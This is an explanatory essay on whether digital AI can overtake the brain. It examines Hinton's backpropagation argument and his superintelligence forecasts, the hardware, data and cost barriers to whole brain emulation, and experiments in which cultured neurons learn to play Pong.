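A network learns by changing its weights, so training requires a way to work out which ones to raise and which to lower. One way is to change a single weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the answer improves. With a trillion weights, that would take a trillion runs for each small step. Backpropagation finds the right direction for every weight in one pass backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards.

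Consider a network with only two weights, 3 and 0.5, and an input of 2. The first weight turns the input into 6, and the second turns 6 into an output of 3. If the correct answer is 5, the output is too low by 2. Backpropagation calculates how strongly to adjust each weight:

- second weight: shortfall × the signal it received = 2 × 6 = 12
- first weight: shortfall × second weight × input = 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2

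Taking a hundredth of each adjustment changes the weights to 3.02 and 0.62, and the output rises from 3 to about 3.74. Repeating the process moves the output closer to 5. In a real network, the same calculation continues back through every layer.

The example also shows why the method is awkward for analogue hardware. Adjusting the first weight requires the value of the second, and adjusting the second requires a record of the signal that passed through it. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that backpropagation needs perfect knowledge of the forward computation. That knowledge is available for a digital chip but not for an analogue machine whose peculiarities haven't been measured.

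Hinton argues that backpropagation may be a better way to learn than the brain's method because large language models hold more knowledge in fewer connections. In MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he’s now scared of the tech* (2023), he said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most a trillion. Yet he judged that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, and concluded that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". By those figures, the model stores tens of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection.

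### Why Hinton changed his mind in 2023

According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton had always believed that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter. During his last couple of years at Google, he looked for a way to run large language models on analogue hardware, using about 30 watts instead of something like a megawatt. He told Sana that he never made it work, but that he came to appreciate digital computation by trying. An analogue machine would have used less energy but could not have shared weights.

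The abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, persuaded Hinton that digital systems were already showing this advantage. He left Google that spring and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. On 25 May he presented the technical argument in Cambridge, in a lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence". In the abstract, published in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he said that large digital systems were probably much better than brains at learning and might soon be far more intelligent than people.

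### Hinton's dates

Before 2023 Hinton had thought superintelligence was a long way off. He has since given several ranges:

| Date of the forecast | Hinton's estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, as he later recalled | 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| December 2024 | the same, in 4 to 19 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| June 2025 | superintelligence in 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 |
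| November 2026 | AI smarter than people in 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

The first two forecasts come from the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm during Nobel week, in which he took a year off his earlier guess. The third comes from an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, in which he added that superintelligence might come sooner or might be 50 years away. He defined it as AI that is much smarter than people and better at almost everything. That is a higher standard than "smarter than us", which may explain the later dates. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports the most recent range, from an American television interview.

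Hinton's forecasts for particular abilities are harder to reconcile. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, at a New York conference in May 2026, he predicted AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and thought it might match Einstein within about 20 years. The forecast for mathematics already looks cautious, given how many mathematicians were acknowledging AI's help by August. The forecast for Einstein is consistent with his prediction that AI will be "smarter than people" in ten years only if "smarter than people" means something less than the best human scientist.

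In October 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong, according to the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika. These date ranges can't have been proved wrong yet, since the earliest begins in 2028. But they don't follow from Hinton's argument about learning, which gives reasons why digital systems could overtake brains but no quantity that grows at a known rate and reaches a threshold. Hinton seems to take his dates from watching AI improve. He told CNN at the end of 2025 that it had "progressed even faster than I thought" (Landymore, *Godfather of AI Warns That It Will Replace Many More Jobs*).

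### Does analogue hardware have to be mortal?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, examined the lecture's argument in a 2023 blog post, *Mortal Komputation*. He questioned whether analogue hardware has to be mortal, whether learning in parallel is decisive, and whether backpropagation is superior to biological learning.

Hinton's conclusion that an analogue machine's knowledge is lost when its hardware fails depends on a design choice. The conclusion holds if the learning procedure relies on properties of the hardware that nobody has measured. Engineers could instead build components that hold each weight accurately enough to read it out and copy it, as designers of memristor chips try to do. The copy would contain errors, but some further training might correct them. This design would give up part of the energy saving so that the model could be moved to new hardware.

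Even a machine whose weights could not be read could teach a successor much faster than a person can teach another. A human teacher produces one sentence every few seconds, while an analogue language model could give its successor a probability for every possible next word many thousands of times a second, day and night. Hinton's description of education as "slow and painful" therefore applies mainly to people, although this process, called distillation, would still be less direct than copying weights.

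### How much does learning in parallel gain?

Comparing a trillion bits with 100 bits exaggerates the advantage of sharing weights, because most of the trillion bits are not new knowledge. Suppose each copy of a model reads 50,000 sentences. At Hinton's 100 bits per sentence, each copy takes in 5 million bits, so its trillion-bit message can contain at most 5 million bits about what it read. The rest only describes how that information affects each weight.

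The main gain comes from the number of copies. Together they have read 500 million sentences, which would take one person 79 years of listening without sleep, but each copy has read only a ten-thousandth of them. No human organisation has a comparable advantage, because colleagues who read different books can't simply merge what they remember.

But adding copies does not speed up learning in proportion. If each copy's proposed change is a noisy estimate of the best one, averaging 10,000 independent estimates reduces the noise only 100-fold. The model still has to take many steps in sequence, because the best change at each step depends on the weights from the previous step. Hinton also specifies that the copies do "a tiny bit of learning" before they share. If they learned separately for months, the same weight might serve different functions in different copies, and averaging the weights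 could make every copy worse.

Parallel learning is most useful where a lot of data already exists, as with text, or where copies can generate their own, as in games and mathematics. It helps less when the result of an action takes years to appear. Ten thousand copies could run ten thousand experiments at once, but each experiment would take as long as before.

### Is backpropagation better than the brain's method?

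Hinton's comparison of knowledge per connection mostly counts knowledge that people write down. A brain also uses its connections to see, walk, handle objects and recognise voices, and nobody knows how to measure these skills in the same units as a chatbot's factual knowledge. GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read.

Hinton's figures in an interview published by AIhub suggest a different explanation. He estimated that people make about 10 billion eye fixations in a lifetime. If each counts as one training example, the brain has 10,000 synapses for every example. A model with a trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, the amount in NVIDIA's projection, has 100 examples for every weight. The model therefore has to fit more experience into fewer connections than the brain does. Backpropagation may be better at packing knowledge into a small network without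 being better at learning from little data.

Hinton disputes the claim that machines need too many examples to learn. A trained language model can pick up a new task from just a few, and he thinks the human advantage disappears if the comparison starts there. This is a fair point, because adults also bring years of earlier learning to a new task. However, the model usually learns from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The ability is evidence that training produced a good learner, but the quick learning does not happen through backpropagation.

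In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton conceded that training on human data might somehow limit models to being not much smarter than people. He has also described an experiment that suggests a model can do better than its training data. He trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half the labels wrong, and its error rate fell to 5 per cent or less. This is less surprising if the wrong labels are spread over the other nine digits, because the correct digit is still the most common label for each shape. The network can therefore correct scattered mistakes, but it would probably learn a mistake that most people shared.

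Hinton argues that models can correct shared mistakes by reasoning. A model can draw a conclusion from some of its beliefs, notice that it contradicts another, and use the contradiction as a signal to change its weights. This requires no new human data. It works best in mathematics, where a program can check each step, and less well where beliefs can be consistent with each other but wrong about the world.

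### What is known about learning in the brain

Many synapses strengthen when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaken when the order is reversed. This rule is local, meaning it uses only information available at the synapse. It can link events that occur together, but it can't by itself determine whether a change at a synapse will improve what the whole brain does. Chemical signals such as dopamine can indicate that an outcome was better or worse than expected, but they reach many synapses at once and don't identify the ones responsible.

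Backpropagation solves this problem, but nobody has shown that the brain does anything equivalent. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) attributes Hinton's search for an alternative to the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex sends errors backwards or stores its activity for a backward pass. Hinton nevertheless believes the brain must somehow estimate which way to change each connection, because learning without that information is much worse. He says how it does this is "a big open question", and the one he would work on if he were still doing research. In the 1980s he was convinced that the answer was the Boltzmann machine, a type of network he had helped to invent, but he no longer thinks so.

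In 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which could run on hardware that nobody fully understands. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes how it replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. One pass uses a good example, such as an image with its correct label, and the other uses a bad one, such as the same image with a wrong label. Without using information from the next layer, each layer adjusts its own weights to raise its "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, for good examples and lower it for bad ones.

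The forward-forward algorithm coordinates layers less well than backpropagation does. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out that it in effect trains a series of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one deep network. Researchers have used it to classify handwritten digits and film reviews, tasks far smaller than training a leading language model. Hinton therefore claims that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure "yet found" for analogue hardware, which leaves open the possibility that evolution found something better.

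Brains also learn on more timescales than current models do. In Hinton's example, someone who hears an unexpected word, such as "cucumber", will recognise it more easily in a noisy recording five minutes later, which he attributes to temporary changes in synapses. AI models have fast-changing activity and slow-changing weights, with nothing in between. Developers avoid temporary weights because these would differ for each input, and a chip works most efficiently when it applies the same weights to many inputs at once. This parallel processing also helps digital systems learn so much.

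### Which advantages belong to the hardware

Part of Hinton's argument is about digital hardware and part is about a training method, and brain-like chips could share some of both:

| Advantage | What it requires | Could a brain-like chip have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and storing a model | Weights that can be read out and reproduced | Yes if digital, approximately if analogue |
| Averaging weight changes | Copies that stay nearly identical, and fast links | Yes if digital, with difficulty if analogue |
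| Backpropagation | An accurate record of the forward computation | Yes if digital, with difficulty if analogue |
| Temporary weights | Weights that change separately for each input | Yes, perhaps more easily than a GPU |

A digital chip can be brain-like. IBM's NorthPole has a brain-like layout, but because it is digital, it can run models trained elsewhere. Engineers can therefore adopt some of the brain's layout without making their models mortal, Hinton's term for models that cannot outlive their hardware.

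If neuroscientists discover that the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, programmers can try it on digital computers, although it may use more energy there than it does in the brain. A living brain, however, can't switch to backpropagation or average its synapses with another brain's. Huszár's doubts about backpropagation therefore weaken Hinton's claim that machines already learn better, but they give less reason to think that brains will keep any advantage in learning.

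## Whole brain emulation: running a brain on a computer

Hinton assumes that what a brain has learned dies with it, because nobody can read out the strengths of its synapses. Whole brain emulation would remove that limit by scanning a brain in enough detail to rebuild it as software and run it on a computer. The copy would begin with the original's knowledge and skills, and its owner could duplicate it or move it to faster hardware. Electronics could then overtake the brain without anyone designing a better mind, since a copy running at 100 times normal speed would do a year's thinking in under four days.

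The proposal also avoids the difficulty Turing foresaw of finding the right program. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need a complete list of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If both were accurate enough, the computer would behave as the brain does.

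### Simulation and emulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

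No practical model can copy every molecule in a brain, so emulation depends on there being a level below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A programmer can emulate an old computer, for example, by reproducing what happens to its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so no such level exists. If the same is true of the brain, emulation is infeasible.

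Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for emulation in their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, different cell types, and activity on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets this standard may still be a poor emulation.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail. They gave no computing dates for the two coarsest, which treat the brain as a set of modules or connected regions, or for the finest, which follows quantum effects. For the other eight they counted the items a model would have to track, then estimated the memory and the operations each would need. At the level of spikes, for example, 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each come to 8,000 terabytes. The table gives the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough for a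 human brain running in real time:

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | FLOP/s | Years for processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | by 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
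| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

The earlier processing date assumes that computing becomes ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, as supercomputers were then doing, and the later one every 6.4 years, the slower pace of ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could have the memory about 14 years sooner and the processing 11 or 19 years sooner. (The figure for level 4 looks too low. Updating 10¹⁵ connections a thousand times a second, at ten operations each, takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.)

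Participants in an informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. The computing power estimated for these levels is a thousand to ten billion times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities without copying a particular brain.

### What became of the hardware dates

Both forecast dates for level 3 processing have passed, as have the earlier date for level 4 processing and the memory dates for levels 3 to 5. Epoch AI's price figures imply that at the end of 2025, $1 million bought about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 90 times what level 3 requires but only about a tenth of what level 4 requires. If Epoch AI's trend continues, $1 million will be enough for level 4 in about 2032, roughly midway between the two forecast dates. The price of computing has recently fallen tenfold every 5.8 years, close to the slower of the roadmap's two rates.

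Memory is further behind on the chips that do most AI computing. A million dollars' worth of NVIDIA's H100s has about 3 terabytes of memory, while level 4 needs 8,000. Sandberg and Bostrom priced ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper, and expected storage to be an easier requirement to meet than arithmetic. But Zanichelli and colleagues now find that memory and the links between chips limit mammal-sized models more than arithmetic does.

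A larger budget overcomes most of this. NVIDIA's planned data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and hold nearly 12,000 terabytes. That would be enough for level 4. For level 5, it would have enough memory but only about a sixtieth of the required processing speed. Even on 64-bit numbers, it would reach 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It still couldn't emulate a human brain, because nobody has collected the data that describes one.

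Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to be held back most by computing power and by money for large scanning facilities. They were right about scanning, but Zanichelli and colleagues call the shortage of data "more fundamental" than any hardware limit, and their review of individual animals supports this.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

An emulation requires three capabilities. Researchers have to record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, map its structure after death, and build a model that fits both. To map the structure, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome. The table shows how far the first two capabilities had come by 2025:

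| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | complete, in several individuals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | about 80 per cent |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | complete | single cells in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2 per cent of the brain | about 1 million |
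| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain | about 100 with one probe |

The worm is the clearest evidence that hardware is not the main obstacle. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and a home computer can easily run a model of its 300 neurons. Yet the best model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but has not reproduced the real worm's learning or most of its other behaviour.

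Emulation is difficult partly because a connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

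Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell with more data at a rate that implies predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Researchers cannot record every neuron in a mammal's brain, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, learning a rule for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and applying that rule to mammals. Researchers are close to having such a data set for the zebrafish larva. One team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours and is now mapping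 its brain. Nobody knows whether a rule learned from fish will work for mice.

### What it costs to map a brain

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. Most of the saving came from using software to trace neurons, with people correcting its mistakes. In the fruit fly, human work fell from 11.2 hours per neuron in an early project to 19 minutes in a later one.

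At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map either for $1 billion, researchers would have to reach these prices:

- mouse: $1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons = about $14 per neuron, a sevenfold reduction
- human: $1 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons = about 1 cent per neuron, a reduction of more than 8,000-fold

The cost fell 165-fold over four decades, from $16,500 to $100. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complex than those of a young fish, so $100 is probably too low a starting point.

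Microscope time alone would use up much of the budget for a mouse brain project. By the report's figures, twenty of the fastest microscopes, running continuously, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. Each costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run, so the total would be between $700 million and $3.5 billion, not including the cost of tracing the neurons. Imaging a human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade and produce more than 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of images before compression.

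Other methods may be cheaper. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue up to 40-fold so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve fine detail, and researchers can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes tracing errors easier to correct. X-ray imaging is faster still. An Asian-Pacific collaboration hopes to scan 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, which would cover a human brain in about ten weeks, but its images will be too coarse to show synapses.

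### A fruit fly with a virtual body

The most complete model of an adult animal's brain is of the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it in 2024 from a connectome with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The team adjusted a single number, the strength of all synapses, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on real flies matched 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions.

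This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot. However, the predictions mainly concerned feeding and antenna cleaning, and the team had tuned the model on feeding. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, unlike those in a living brain.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as joining existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain model, reads the activity of a few of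 the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body, and converts that activity into movement.

The connectome does not produce the walking. Eon Systems used separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects them. The brain model steers and sets the pace, much as a driver does without working the engine. The visual system is connected but has little influence on what the fly does, and the model has no hunger, hormones or learning. The company itself writes that the result does not prove that structure is sufficient to recover all of a fly's behaviour. It does not give the hardware or the speed, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single GPU can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. (Shiu is one of the report's authors and owns shares in Eon Systems.)

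Newer maps may supply some of what is missing. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* covers another map, which traces connections between the nervous system and the rest of the body. That map suggests that much of the control of behaviour happens in local circuits, which Eon Systems replaced with trained controllers.

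### The mouse cortex and human-sized models

In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the voltage in each, which makes it far more detailed than the fly model. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, although Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

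The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the mouse cortex in a resting state. The demonstration involved no behaviour, and the cortex contains about an eighth of a mouse's neurons. The model is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. GeekWire reports that the team used databases of cell types and connections instead.

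The Blue Brain Project drew similar criticism. It modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, placing synapses where simulated branches came close together. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is only statistically realistic. Many combinations of settings can also produce the same overall activity, so a good match with recordings does not show that the model works as the brain does.

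Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain too, all with much simpler neurons than the mouse cortex model:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly with body (2026) | about 140,000 | 50 million | not published | not published | food-seeking, cleaning, feeding |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 times slower than life | resting activity |
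| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower | firing rates and an eye reflex |
| Whole human brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower | brain-scan signals, ratings of images |

The whole-brain model takes its connections from scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes, each containing millions of neurons. After fitting the model to one kind of scan, the team used it to predict how people rated the emotional content of pictures. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66, accounting for 43 per cent of the variation. A much smaller statistical model might have done as well, so the result is weak evidence that the simulated neurons behave like real ones.

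The number of neurons simulated is a particularly poor measure of progress. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons, about as many as in a human brain, and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, the program regenerated each connection whenever it was needed instead of storing it, so it could not hold the wiring of a real brain.

Running a simple model at full speed no longer takes a supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues' summary puts the requirement for a mouse brain at 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and their full report gives a lower processing figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Seven Rubin chips would provide enough of both for about $25 an hour. For a human brain they estimate 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and up to 3,000 terabytes, well within the capacity of the 40,000-chip data centre if its connections are fast enough.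 Cheap computing has not produced a working copy of a mouse brain, or even a worm's. The mammal-sized models also run slower than the brains they represent, so the expected speed advantage has not yet appeared.

### Whether emulation could come first

In 2008 it seemed plausible that emulation would arrive before other forms of advanced AI. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation had a well-defined goal and measurable steps, whereas nobody could tell how far AI research was from success. They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 was detailed enough, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They also said that AI might overtake emulation.

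AI has since improved much faster than emulation. Hinton's latest forecast is that AI will become smarter than people between 2029 and 2036. Even if 30,000 electron microscopes started imaging a human brain today, they would finish around 2036, and researchers would still have to trace the neurons and work out how each one behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at the level of single cells will probably never be possible. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

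The leaders of the mouse project are more hopeful about scaling up. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Arkhipov said that the simulation "shows the door is open" to much larger models. Yamazaki, in GEN, called it "only the first step" towards models of whole brains and eventually human ones. Neither gives a date, and Arkhipov also co-wrote the 2025 report, which treats lack of data as a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power.

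AI could speed up the development of emulation, since automatic tracing has already removed much of the human work from mapping and better models may remove most of the rest. But any AI capable of solving the remaining problems would itself rival the brain, and would probably arrive before emulation. Some researchers still want emulations because they hope a machine built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values, which would be useful even if other machines were already more intelligent.

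## Improving the biological side: cultured neurons and genetic selection

Biological intelligence could improve too, although forecasts of machines overtaking the brain almost always treat it as fixed. Even emulation would copy the brain as it is. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, already sells a computer that contains living human neurons. So far the neurons have learned a few simple games from very little experience, but nobody has shown that they can do useful computing more cheaply than a chip. Some scientists also expect parents to select embryos for intelligence. This might eventually have larger effects, but each round of selection takes about a generation.

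### How neurons in a dish play a game

Researchers take neurons from mouse embryos or grow them from stem cells made from human blood or skin cells. They spread the neurons over a grid of electrodes, where the cells connect to one another in a pattern nobody designed. An electrode can make nearby neurons fire with a small pulse, and it can also detect their spikes.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, divide the use of such a culture into encoding, the neurons' response, decoding and feedback. The best-known example is the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a ball. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, set it up as follows:

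- Encoding: the choice among eight electrodes gives the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, gives its distance.
- Response: activity spreads from those electrodes through the culture's own connections.
- Decoding: a computer counts spikes in the regions assigned to "up" and "down" and moves the paddle in the direction with more activity.
- Feedback: after a hit, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they pulse at random places and times for four seconds, and the game restarts.

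The researchers did not give the neurons any chemical reward. They relied on the free energy principle of Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors, which holds that neural systems act to make their input more predictable. On this principle, a culture should come to avoid misses because they bring random pulses. Kagan and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that rapid regular pulses stabilise the connections that produced a hit and random pulses disrupt those that produced a miss.

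### The 2022 Pong experiment

The main experiment compared average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with that in the remaining fifteen.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | yes |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42, from 20 cultures | no |
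| Electrodes in fluid without cells | 80 | no |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | no |

The improvement was fairly consistent across sessions. In human cultures, the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions (the reported t value, 10.44, divided by the square root of the number of sessions). In mouse cultures, it was about 0.6 times. These figures overstate the certainty, because sessions from the same culture are not independent.

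They also don't show that the neurons played well. A later paper from the same group reports an average of 69 rallies per session, or one every 17 seconds. The feedback and pause after each miss took eight of those seconds, leaving about nine for play. The researchers counted anything above three hits as a long rally. Human cultures had the longest average rallies by the end, but they began worse than the empty electrodes, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.

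A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Cultures improved significantly when a miss triggered random pulses. They did less well when a miss was followed by silence, and worse still when the ball just bounced back. This is good evidence that the neurons were responding to the consequences of their activity and that electrical stimulation alone did not cause the improvement. Human kidney cells, which produce no spikes, did not improve.

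### What "learning" meant

The paper's title says that the neurons "learn and exhibit sentience", and most of the public dispute was about the claim of sentience. Thirty neuroscientists signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter about what they called a widespread negative reaction among scientists. The Science Media Centre published a milder comment from an outside expert, who called the work "super cool" but described the results as simple circuit responses.

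The Pong team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had used "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They agreed that the field needed standard definitions and proposed that papers include glossaries.

Whether the neurons learned matters more for a comparison with machines. The controls support the claim that they did if learning means only that feedback improves behaviour, but not if the improvement must also last. Kagan and colleagues found no robust gains from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each session. The researchers suggest that cortical cells are poorly suited to long-term memory. This limitation is more serious for computing than for neuroscience, because a practical computer has to retain its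 program between sessions.

### Neurons against algorithms at equal experience

Brains' clearest advantage over machines is sample efficiency, and Cortical Labs claims its cultures share it. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared the cultures' Pong results with those of three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Each algorithm played 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes, and the researchers repeated the test with 150 random starting points.

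The cultures averaged longer rallies than all three algorithms. The researchers suspected that the algorithms had too much to process, since they received a 1,600-pixel picture while the neurons had eight electrodes. So they gave the algorithms only the positions of the ball and paddle, and then only the position of the ball, but the cultures still averaged longer rallies. With tens of thousands of rallies, however, all three algorithms overtook the cultures.

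The neurons would take two days to play 10,000 rallies, whereas a computer can run a simulated game much faster than real time. The algorithms also started with no knowledge of the game. A program that simply moves the paddle towards the ball needs no experience, so the result is about learning from scratch and is only weak evidence of which hardware is better for playing Pong.

Zhou and colleagues made a more careful comparison using a different task, in which the player searches for food on a grid of 36 squares by following a smell. They tested 1,296 ways of stimulating the neurons, in 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours of play. They also tried about 9,500 settings for the competing algorithm, a small deep Q-network (DQN). With 150 moves each, the best cultures scored 18% more than the best DQNs, or 25% more if the moves were split into five episodes with rests between them. The DQN needed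 at least four times as many episodes to catch up.

In the best 1 per cent of trials, the culture's choice among three moves matched the signal 39 per cent of the time in the first episode and 53 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Picking the best trials afterwards exaggerates the effect, since some will have done well by luck. In the best 10 per cent, the match rate rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Electrodes without cells stayed near 10 per cent.

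Learning from a quarter as many trials matters little when trials are quick to run. At the best settings, the neurons took 6 to 12 seconds to make one move and receive feedback, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes. A computer can simulate four times as many moves in seconds. The advantage would be valuable where each trial is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot, but nobody has yet shown that it extends to such tasks. Researchers at Cortical Labs led or co-led all of these studies, so an independent replication would make the results more convincing.

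### Who was playing Doom?

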